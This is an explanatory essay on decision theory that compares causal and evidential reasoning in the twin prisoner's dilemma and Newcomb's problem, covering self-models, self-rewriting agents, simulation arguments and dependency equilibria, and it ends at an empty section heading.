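# Reflective self-modelling in decision theory: how copies, correlated procedures and attention to one's own procedure affect choice

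## Deciding when others run the same procedure as you

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions when the result also depends on things outside its control. In most textbook cases, those things have nothing to do with how the agent thinks, as when a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella in case it rains. But sometimes they include other agents that reason as the chooser does, such as a copy of the chooser, a program that came out of the same training, or someone who knows the chooser well enough to predict what it will do. Even if the chooser cannot influence these agents, its choice is evidence about theirs, and philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether a rational agent should take that evidence into account when choosing.

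*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) observes that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's code.

### Two problems

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who cannot communicate, each of whom either cooperates or defects. It goes back to an experiment that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Any payoffs will do so long as a player does best by defecting against a cooperator, next best when both cooperate, worse when both defect, and worst of all by cooperating with a defector. The usual numbers are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, took over from the political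 scientist Robert Axelrod. Your own payoffs are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting (5 rather than 3 if they cooperate, 1 rather than 0 if they defect), so decision theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Yet two players who both defect get only 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

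In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is a copy or near-copy of you, and you both know it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a version in which both players know they reason the same way from the same considerations. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later, and each cares only about their own payoff. If the copy is perfect, both players make the same choice, so they either cooperate and get 3 each or defect and get 1 each.

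The other problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, comes from *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969). You see a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

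| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one, since it adds $1,000 whether or not the opaque box contains $1,000,000. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

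The philosopher David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. Replacing the other prisoner with a predictor gives Newcomb's problem. Lewis then argued that the prediction need not come before the choice, and that nobody need believe it. The problem requires only a process that your choice cannot influence and whose outcome would be good evidence of that choice. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of you faces a replica of your situation. The most readily available replica is your fellow prisoner, who is in the same predicament. Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have both argued that the two problems differ in important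 ways, but the payoffs match, and the calculations below treat them alike.

### Procedures and policies

Phrases such as "reasons the same way" have several meanings, and two agents can fit one without fitting another. Axelrod's computer tournament, which Hofstadter describes, illustrates this. Each submitted program played the prisoner's dilemma 200 times against every other program and against a copy of itself. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates on the first move and then repeats its opponent's last move.

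The decision procedure here is the program, the computation that turns information into a choice. Its input is the history of moves so far, and its output is its next move. Its policy assigns a move to every history it might face. A different program, such as a table with one line per history, could have the same policy. Two copies of Tit for Tat can make opposite moves in the same round if one has just met a cooperator and the other a defector. They are still copies because they run the same procedure on different inputs.

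Two copies with the same policy and the same input may still act differently if the policy involves chance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by defining a policy as a map from each history to a probability distribution over actions.

### Two rules for ranking acts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes to expect on learning that one has performed them. For an act *a* and the possible states of the world *s*, the value of the act is

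V(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

where u is how good the outcome is and P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of the state given that one performs the act.

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they would cause. Its defenders have written the rule in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that these agree on ordinary cases. In Lewis's version,

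U(*a*) = Σ P(*k*) × u(*a*, *k*)

where each *k* is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts. In the two problems above, *k* comes down to one fact beyond the agent's reach: what the other player does, or what is in the opaque box. The probability of that fact does not vary with the act, and this is the whole difference between the rules.

Under the causal rule, if *q* is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is larger for every possible *q*. In Newcomb's problem, if *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. Because the causal reasoner holds that nothing done now can change *q*, they defect and take both boxes, however closely the other player resembles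 them and however reliable the predictor is.

The evidential reasoner needs a different number, the match probability *m*: the probability that the other agent makes the same choice as you. In Newcomb's problem it is the probability that the forecast is right. Suppose for now that *m* is the same whichever act you choose. Cooperating is worth 3*m*, because a match brings 3 and a mismatch 0. Defecting is worth 1*m* + 5(1 − *m*), or 5 − 4*m*. Cooperation comes out ahead when

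3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, that is, when *m* > 5/7, or about 0.714.

With a perfect copy, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 1. If the other player matches your choice with probability 0.9, the expected value is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. At a probability of 0.6, defecting is better, with an expected value of 2.6 compared with 1.8 for cooperating.

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner values one box at $1,000,000*m* and both boxes at $1,000*m* + $1,001,000(1 − *m*), or $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*m*, where *m* is the probability that the prediction matches the choice. The reasoner therefore takes one box when *m* > 0.5005. Lewis gave the general threshold as (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. A predictor that barely beats a coin toss is enough to make evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices. If the predictor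 is right 99 times in 100, the evidential reasoner values one box at $990,000 and both at $11,000.

The thresholds differ because the payoffs differ. If T, R, P and S are the payoffs from best to worst, the evidential reasoner cooperates when *m* exceeds (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)), which gives both 5/7 and 0.5005. The larger the gain from joint cooperation (R − P) is relative to the spread between the best and worst payoffs (T − S), the weaker the resemblance needed for cooperation.

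The assumption that *m* is the same for both acts is questionable. Let *a* be the chance of a match if you cooperate and *b* the chance of a match if you defect. In Newcomb's problem, only the average of the two matters. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is better when 3*a* + 4*b* > 5, so knowing the average is not enough. Suppose you think the other player will copy you with probability *s* and will otherwise defect regardless. If you defect, the other player is then certain to defect too, so *b* is 1 and cooperation is better whenever *s* is above 1/3. Being 60% similar can therefore favour either act, depending on how the other player behaves in the remaining 40% of cases.

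This ambiguity arises with current language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma along with a score for their similarity to the other player. Without any mention of similarity, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. With the score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. In many of their written explanations, the models treated the score as the chance of a match, and most often assumed that a player who did not match would defect. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker over whom it had no control. These results are evidence only about how models respond to a stated score, which was not based on any measurement.

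### Where the correlation comes from

Exact copying is the clearest source of matching choices. If a procedure involves no chance and two copies of it receive the same input, their outputs must agree, so the match probability is 1. If either condition fails, the outputs can differ. For example, two copies that each toss a private fair coin match half the time, which is too seldom for either threshold, and the result of one toss gives no information about the other. Lewis allowed for this case. When two prisoners are alike in choosing at random, he held, both views of rationality favour defection.

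*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of games between copies of one language model, found that the copies tend to choose the same action. This raises their joint payoff when they need to match, but works against them when they need to take different roles. Copies that reason identically from identical information have no reason to choose different roles, so they need some difference in input, such as a player number, before a shared policy can lead them to different actions.

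Exact copies are also rare. Kundu and colleagues note that an exact copy of an AI agent built on a language model would need the same underlying model stored at the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same instructions.

A shared origin is much more common. Organisms share genes, and many AI agents are instances of one base model with different instructions. Meulemans and colleagues add that agents with no common ancestry can arrive at similar strategies because they faced similar tasks. Two players may also match because both are rational or, as Lewis pointed out, because both are prone to the same sort of irrationality. How much any of this raises the probability of a match in a particular game is an empirical question. Kundu and colleagues compared five models from four developers and found similarity scores from 62% to 99% on tests of moral judgement, personality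 and decision theory, but far less agreement on a very hard knowledge exam. Agreement on a questionnaire is only indirect evidence that two systems would make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. Identical and fraternal twins cooperate more often than strangers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no suggestion that they do so by reasoning about their resemblance.

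A predictor's action can correlate with the chooser's even if the two are nothing alike, because the predictor can study the chooser's code or past behaviour and act on a forecast. The predictor need not be superhuman. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. If the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the programmers match the choice they predict, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, conditional on the agent's choice, whenever their accuracy exceeds 5/7. If a predictor works by simulation, part of it runs the chooser's procedure, so prediction becomes a form of copying.

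### Why the agent needs a model of itself

Much of the theory of artificial agents treats the agent as separate from its environment, which receives its actions and supplies its observations. Such an agent needs beliefs only about its environment. This separation breaks down when the environment contains a copy of the agent or something that predicts it. To forecast what a predictor will do, the agent has to work out what the predictor expects it to do, so it also needs beliefs about itself.

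The agent needs a self-model, a representation of how it chooses or will choose. Meulemans and colleagues formalise this by giving the agent beliefs about whole "universes" that include its own behaviour. Its self-model is the set of probabilities it assigns to its own next action, given the history so far. Its model of the environment is the set of probabilities it assigns to what it will observe next, given the history and that action. Since both come from one set of beliefs, a fact about the agent can change what it expects of others. Suppose a player is certain that the other player is an exact copy with the same input, but has not yet worked out what their shared procedure will output and thinks cooperation and defection equally likely. It gives the other player a one-half chance of cooperating, but if it supposes that it will cooperate itself, that chance rises to 1. A player with no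 self-model has nothing to connect the two choices, so its estimate stays at one-half.

A self-model can also cause problems by predicting the agent's choice with certainty. An agent certain that it will defect gives cooperation a probability of zero, so P(*s* | cooperate) is zero divided by zero. The evidential formula then gives no value for cooperating, even though the agent is supposed to be considering it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this failure in *Embedded Agency*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series about agents that are part of the world they reason about. They also ask whether a robot with the same code and experiences as another should act as if its decisions control both. They suggest that the answer depends on where the robot draws the boundary around itself.

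This problem combines two questions. The first is whether it counts in favour of an act that other agents will probably match it, when the act does not cause them to. The second is which procedure the agent should reason about: this single act, the program that produces it, the policy that covers every input, or a wider family of similar programs. "Attention" can refer to the choice of which computation to reason about and how much to reason about it, though it is not an established technical term in decision theory.

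In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the best way to program an agent that will play against its copy depends on whether the programmer acts before or after the copying. If she alters one agent after the copying but before the game, she does best for that agent by making it defect, since the change doesn't affect its twin. If she writes the code before the copying, she does best by making it cooperate, because both players will run whatever she writes.

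## The causal view, on which a copy's choice is outside your control

Causal decision theory supports both pieces of advice to the programmer because it evaluates her changes only by their effects. A player already in the game is in the same position as the programmer after the copying, because its choice determines its own move and has no effect on its twin's.

### The dominance argument

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the argument for defecting against a copy runs as follows.

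1. The copy will either cooperate or defect, and nothing you do now affects which.
2. Either way, defecting makes you better off: you get 5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0.
3. You should not choose an act if you are sure that another would cause you to be better off, whatever the world turns out to be like.

It follows that you should defect. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, calls step 3 the causal dominance principle and treats it as central to causal decision theory. Step 1 is needed because the same reasoning fails when your choice affects the outcome. A student might reason that, whether she passes or fails her exam, she would rather spend the evening at the cinema. Her reasoning fails because revising affects whether she passes. Your choice has no such effect on what a copy in another room chooses.

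One objection is that a perfect copy never cooperates while you defect, so you can't get the 5 in step 2. Causal theorists reply that this confuses two kinds of conditional. You can be certain that if you cooperate, your copy will turn out to have cooperated, but this shows only what your act is a sign of. To find out what your act would cause, you have to ask what would happen if you acted differently while everything outside your influence stayed the same. If the copy is in fact cooperating, it would still be cooperating if you defected. Lewis describes the dispute over Newcomb's problem in these terms in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, where people who take one box are convinced by conditionals about what will be so, and people who take both are convinced by conditionals about what would be so.

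However, "would" can be read in two ways. In an example that McNamara takes from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Fred steps back from the edge of a roof with no net below it. One onlooker says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another, who knows that Fred would never jump without a net, says that if he had jumped, he would have lived. The second onlooker is "backtracking", or changing the past to make sense of the supposed act. So is a player who says "if I had cooperated, my copy would have cooperated too". Lewis argued that backtracking conditionals are no guide to an act's effects. He held that we should instead imagine a world whose history matches ours until just before the choice, when a small violation of the laws of nature brings about the other act, and in that world the copy does whatever it does in ours.

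This account runs into a problem when an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. McNamara describes a bet that pays $1 if they determine that you accept it and costs you $1 if they do not. Accepting guarantees a win, since you will accept only if the past and the laws determine that you do. Yet an agent that expects to decline, and holds the past fixed, will conclude that accepting would probably lose money. McNamara, who favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, responds by letting context determine which facts to hold fixed. A deterministic program facing its copy is in a similar position. To keep defecting, a causal theorist must revise the theory so that it favours accepting the bet without also letting the copy's choice vary with the player's.

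### Lewis's argument that the dilemma is Newcomb's problem

Lewis claims that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem in which the other prisoner is a replica that takes the predictor's place. This extends the dominance argument from predictors to ordinary people. For Lewis, a replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or a pattern of beads on an abacus, and even a poor replica would count. Each prisoner is the other's replica, so the dilemma contains two Newcomb problems side by side.

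If Lewis is right, anyone who takes both boxes but cooperates with a copy holds conflicting opinions about one problem. Lewis himself favoured taking both boxes and defecting, however alike the prisoners were and however certain they were of deciding alike. Since prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, he also used the identity of the two problems to argue against dismissing Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to bother with.

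### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually end up richer than causal reasoners, as do copies who cooperate with each other. Critics of causal decision theory argue that if its followers were choosing rationally, they wouldn't end up poorer.

Lewis replied that people who take both boxes never had a chance at the million, because by the time they chose, the predictor had already reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the irrational choice does not cause the reward. In the dialogue *Riches and Rationality*, a character who takes both boxes complains that her rival's winnings prove nothing, because the rival had more money in front of her. The same argument applies to twins, since a cooperator who got 3 points had a cooperating twin and would have got 5 by defecting.

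In the Oxford master's thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett reports a related reply from the philosopher James Joyce. From the agent's standpoint, the amount already waiting for her is some fixed sum *N*, so she is choosing between *N* and *N* + 1,000 dollars. Comparing a million with a thousand means abandoning that standpoint. Barnett accepts this reply, although Barnett thinks one should take only one box.

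Lewis's moral was that a good enough predictor can always make the rational choice the one that leaves you poorer. He also wanted to show that everyone must accept this, but found that he couldn't. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that evidential decision theory condemns.

- If the theory condemns taking one box, the million goes to people who take one box, and the theory then favours taking one.
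- If it condemns taking both, the million goes to people who take both, and the theory then favours taking both.
- If it ranks the two acts equally, nobody gets a million. Taking both is then better by $1,000, so the acts are not equal after all.

No predictor could lead an evidential reasoner to foresee that the choice it considers rational will leave it poorer, so such a reasoner can consistently treat foreseeable poverty as a sign of error. Lewis called the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also concludes that the argument from wealth does not settle the debate. The argument therefore has force only for someone who already doubts the causal standard.

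### Schwarz on the best act and the best disposition

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory (FDT), which ranks acts by supposing that one's decision procedure outputs them. In his published report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, he grants that some agents would be better off if they were irrational, but denies that this makes their choices rational. In one of his examples, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT can recommend refusing, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

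Schwarz distinguishes two ways of measuring success. The first compares how the available acts turn out in a given decision problem. By this measure, the causal reasoner wins even when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, since taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they contain. The second also counts how an agent's disposition affects which problems it meets, which matters to an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better on the second measure if they followed FDT. But the best design depends on the environment. If someone set out to punish followers of FDT by offering them only bad options, the engineer would be wise to build something else.

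Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma. Schwarz answers that causal theorists will not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because its outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box. He offers a case in which FDT does worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So under FDT he has children and is miserable. One commenter objected that this case is also unfair because it gives followers of FDT worse options than causal reasoners, which is the complaint causal theorists make about Newcomb's problem.

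Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises, which leaves the dispute roughly where Lewis left it. But his distinction shows that "this agent would be better off with another disposition" and "this agent should act otherwise now" are separate claims, and that inferring the second from the first requires an argument. Barnett discusses an example from Derek Parfit that illustrates the difference. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats stop working on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it does not follow that his actions under its influence are rational.

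### Caring about the copy

A causal reasoner who cares about its copy may cooperate without treating its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Schwarz points out that caring about the copy changes which act is dominant. Suppose the reasoner values each of the copy's points at a fraction *w* of one of its own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when *w* > 2/3. If the copy defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better when *w* > 1/4. A reasoner with *w* above 2/3 therefore cooperates whatever it expects the copy to do.

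Schwarz would build agents this way, and he suggests evolution may have done something similar with us. Another commenter objected that this blurs the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. The approach also doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, as Schwarz acknowledges, though he thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

In reply to a reader, Schwarz developed a case that is harder to dismiss. Three pilots work from the same data and fly a plane by majority vote. There is a tiny chance that cosmic rays have affected one of them, in which case it would be best to divert to the nearest airport. Each pilot's vote matters only if the other two disagree, and disagreement suggests that something has gone wrong. Voting to divert is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so three causal reasoners would divert every flight. Schwarz called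 this perplexing and noted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up. Caring more about one another would not help the pilots, because they already want the same thing.

### Committing in advance

A causal reasoner that expects to meet a predictor next week has a good causal reason to commit today to taking one box, since the commitment will affect the prediction. Similarly, an agent about to be copied has reason to commit to cooperating if the copy will inherit the commitment.

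The commitment has to come early enough to affect the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if a predictor based its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal reasoner would have no reason to commit itself at any later time.

It also doesn't follow that an agent should act as if it had made a commitment just because making it would have been wise. In an example of Barnett's, a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but you get $100 off if you registered last year. Registering and then joining would have gained you $50. If you can't remember whether you registered, and the probability you give to having done so is *p*, your expected gain from joining now is 100*p* − 50 dollars, so you should join only if *p* is at least 1/2.

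### Rewriting yourself today

A program that can edit its own code can commit itself without outside help. Suppose that a causal reasoner rewrites itself at noon today, expecting to face Newcomb's problem many times with perfectly accurate predictors. Some will examine its code after noon. Others examined it this morning, and *q* is the probability that one of these has already put the million in the box. At noon, the agent assigns these values to the rules it could write:

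| Predictor examined the code | New rule: take one box | New rule: take both |
|---|---|---|
| After noon | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Before noon | $1,000,000*q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |

A causal agent that rewrites itself at noon writes code that takes one box if the prediction came from an examination after noon and both boxes if it came from an earlier one. The code takes both boxes in the earlier case even if the predictor foresaw the rewrite. The new program likewise cooperates with copies made from it that afternoon. But if neither twin can read the other's new code, it defects against a twin made the day before, even one that rewrote itself at noon in exactly the same way.

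Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the time of rewriting as having "magical significance" for the new agent. Any agents it builds will inherit the same cutoff time. The objection is that this time has nothing to do with how well anyone predicts the agent. A predictor that looked at 11:59 may be as accurate as one that looked at 12:01, yet the agent earns $1,000 from the first and $1,000,000 from the second.

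A causal theorist can reply that the date is not arbitrary, because it marks when the agent's decision began to have effects. Someone who starts saving at 40 does not regret leaving the years before 40 out of the plan. On this view the morning's predictions are already fixed, and an agent who took one box in those cases would forgo $1,000 each time. The reply is consistent, but it rests on the assumption in dispute, that only effects count. It also means that causal decision theory recommends replacing itself with a different decision procedure when the agent has the chance. Joyce sees no contradiction in wanting to become the kind of agent that takes one box while holding that it is rational to take both.

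A causal reasoner will sometimes not rewrite itself even when the other party has yet to act. In a case that Barnett takes from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original code can release a virus that costs each of them $150 unless the agent pays him $100. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it always refuses. Because the researcher will judge by the old code, the agent treats the probability *p* that he releases the virus as fixed. Rewriting would then cost the agent $150*p* on average, while leaving its code alone would cost $100*p*, since it would pay, so it leaves its code alone. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not have released it if the agent were the kind that rewrites itself.

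### Choosing at the level of policies

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, keeps the causal standard but applies it to something other than the act. Ordinary causal decision theory imagines reaching in and changing the act, then traces the effects. Barnett's theory imagines changing the policy that produces the act:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(policy = be an agent that does *a* in this problem)) × u(*o*)

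Here *o* ranges over outcomes, and "do" means setting the policy by intervention and following its effects forward. The policy causes both the act and the prediction, so the agent takes one box. In the blackmail case, the original code causes the researcher's copy to act as it does, so the agent rewrites itself.

The theory must identify the policy with something physical, and Barnett chooses the earliest physical system that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. Earlier states of the universe may determine the policy, but they do not implement it. Whether copies should cooperate therefore depends on how they were made. Suppose a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent from it. The writing is the policy of both agents, so each should cooperate with the other. If the professor instead writes only "design an agent employing your favourite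 decision theory", and the students independently produce that same algorithm, neither agent's policy causes the other's behaviour, so the case for cooperating disappears.

A traditional causal theorist will object that an agent deliberating now has no more influence over its original code than over the opaque box. Barnett answers that choosing an act in every problem is the same thing as choosing a policy. Even if that is true, it does not explain how today's choice could affect what was on the whiteboard. Barnett's theory also requires the agent to disregard what it has observed since its policy came into being. Barnett admits that this looks irrational in some cases but accepts it.

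### Thinking you might be the simulation

If a predictor works by simulating you, and the simulation can't tell that it is one, then you may be the simulation. In that case your choice does cause the contents of the box. Cooper and colleagues calculate that taking one box adds $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and costs $1,000 if you are not. If the two possibilities are equally likely, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average. It is still better as long as the probability that you are the simulation is above about one in a thousand.

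The reply also works for imperfect predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads and simulates you on tails, so that it is right 75% of the time. People disagree about whether your probability of being the simulation should be 1/4 or 1/3, but either is easily high enough for the causal view to recommend taking only that box.

The possibility that you are a simulation can also produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, if the other player decides by simulating you and copying the simulation's choice. If you are the simulation, cooperating gains the real you at least 3 points. If you are the real player, it loses you at most 2. So cooperating is better whenever the probability that you are the simulation exceeds 2/5. But the simulation has a reason to cooperate only if it cares about the real player's points. The argument also gives no reason to cooperate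 to two ordinary copies who each want points for themselves. Neither is simulating the other, and even if you can't tell which of the two you are, defecting gets you more in both cases.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, whether or not it is literally a simulation. They also ask how far suitable beliefs about "which one am I?" can make causal decision theory agree with the policy that looks best in advance. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays against her twin Theodora, who faces the choice twice without remembering the first time. The probability that Theodora cooperates is a curved function of the probability that Dorothea does. Dorothea can treat Theodora as running three simulations of her on each occasion and usually following the majority. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself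 a 1/7 chance of being real.

They prove that if the other agent's behaviour varies smoothly with one's own, there are always beliefs of this kind under which the causal theory permits the best advance policy. If the other agent's behaviour jumps at some point, then in some cases no reasonable beliefs of this kind achieve this. Even where the method works, Dorothea must assign a 6/7 chance to being a simulation inside her twin, although in the story the twin only reasons much as she does.

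## The evidential view, on which your choice tells you what similar agents will do

To cooperate with its twin, an evidential reasoner only has to believe that the twin is more likely to cooperate if the reasoner does. It doesn't have to suppose that it might be a simulation inside the twin. Defenders of the view have to explain what justifies the belief that the two choices are correlated, and whether that belief still holds once the reasoner has noticed which choice it is inclined to make.

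### Superrationality

Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for cooperation between players who expect one another to reason alike, and he tested it on friends and colleagues. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, gives a simplified version of the test. Twenty people receive the same letter and cannot communicate. Anyone who answers C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. D is the dominant answer, since it adds $5 whatever the others do. But each person gets $38 if everyone answers C, compared with $5 if everyone answers D.

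The letter says that all the players are rational. Hofstadter argued that if one answer is the rational one, every player will find it, so each need only compare $38 with $5. He denied that this gives anyone power over the others. Similarly, a child who works out that 507 divided by 13 is 39 can expect other competent children to get the same answer, without having influenced them.

A causal theorist can agree that rational players will all make the same choice and still hold that this choice is to defect. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, raises this objection to the older "mirror principle", which says that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Mutual defection satisfies that principle just as well as mutual cooperation does.

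Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity, which doesn't require anyone to establish that the players are rational. The argument depends on how much more likely another player is to cooperate if you do than if you don't, a difference we can call the gap. (If the match probability *m* is the same for both acts, the gap is 2*m* − 1.) Answering C costs you $5 and raises the amount you can expect from the other nineteen players by $38 times the gap, so it is worth doing when the gap exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13. With more players, a smaller gap would be enough.

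Information about the other players can lead evidential reasoners to defect. In another of Oesterheld's examples, you are about to post your C when a postal worker with an almost perfect record of predicting the replies tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own answer is now hardly any further evidence about theirs, so D is better by nearly $5. If every player hears such a report, they all defect, and they would do so even if they were told that everyone else was cooperating. The extra information can therefore leave evidential reasoners with less money.

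### Carlsmith's deterministic twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which two agents' choices are certain to match. The player is a deterministic program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and give both programs the same inputs, including a room with a whiteboard. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Even if the programs are light-years apart, whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, and if one sends the million, so does the other.

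Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy to take the thousand, and objects to the calculation that leads a causal reasoner to take it. A causal reasoner who is 99% sure that its copy will take the thousand values sending the million at $10,000. But a program that sends the million always receives a million from its copy, so it should not expect $10,000. Causal theorists would again reply that an act should be judged by what it would bring about, not by what it is a sign of.

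Carlsmith concludes that an agent can, in a sense, control things it does not cause, including things in the past. Suppose the authorities made the copy on Monday and the programs choose on Friday. What Monday's program would do with Friday's inputs was already settled on Monday. If the agent is still free on Friday, as compatibilists about free will believe, then its choice decides what was already true of Monday's program. The choice doesn't change the past, but in a deterministic world nobody changes the future either, and people still make choices about it.

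He is much surer that the causal view is wrong than of any replacement, and he does not conclude that evidential decision theory is correct. He suspects that a good replacement would have agents follow policies they would have wanted to commit to before learning some of what they now know.

The argument is most persuasive when the twins always make the same choice. Carlsmith still recommends cooperating if they wear different hats or the copying introduced small errors, as long as the correlation remains strong. He would say the same if the authorities had changed the copy's values, so that one twin wanted flourishing civilisations and the other wanted paperclips. Imperfect copies playing only with toy money might soon diverge, because nothing would constrain their whims, but Carlsmith is concerned with whether they choose alike when the stakes are real.

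### Dependency equilibria

The Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution, excludes this kind of correlation because it treats the players' choices as probabilistically independent. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn 2003) proposes an alternative that allows the choices to depend on each other.

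Let *p* be a joint probability distribution over what the two players do, which both accept as a description of their situation. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act *a* that has positive probability and every alternative *a*′,

Σ *p*(*b* | *a*) × u(*a*, *b*) ≥ Σ *p*(*b* | *a*′) × u(*a*′, *b*)

where the sums run over the other player's acts *b*, and if the same condition holds for the other player. In other words, players give positive probability only to acts that are best by the evidential formula. The condition for a Nash equilibrium has the plain probability *p*(*b*) on both sides.

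Like the evidential formula, this one assigns no value to an act with probability zero. Spohn solves this by approaching *p* through a sequence of distributions that give every combination of acts positive probability, and requiring the inequality to hold in the limit.

On the evidential view, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and mutual defection has a small probability ε, each of the two mixed outcomes has probability ε², and mutual cooperation has the rest. If ε is 0.01, a player who cooperates can expect 2.9997 points and one who defects can expect 1.04. As ε shrinks, these values approach 3 and 1, so in the limit both players are certain to cooperate and neither has a better option. Defection still dominates, but the players never compare the two acts while holding the other's choice fixed.

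Mutual defection is a dependency equilibrium too, because every Nash equilibrium is one. Another arises when each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect and the match probability is exactly 5/7, which makes both acts worth 15/7 points. The concept therefore permits cooperation but doesn't require it. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus point out in *Dependency Equilibria* that cooperation would be required if rational players also had to avoid any equilibrium when another is better for everyone.

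Without some such rule, players can get stuck in very bad equilibria. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If each is convinced that the other will always choose the opposite act, both acts are worth nothing and neither has a reason to switch. There are also many equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that a typical game's Nash equilibria are isolated points, whereas its dependency equilibria come from a high-dimensional set. So to predict what players will do, one has to know why their beliefs are correlated in one way and not another.

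### Putting one's own decision into the picture

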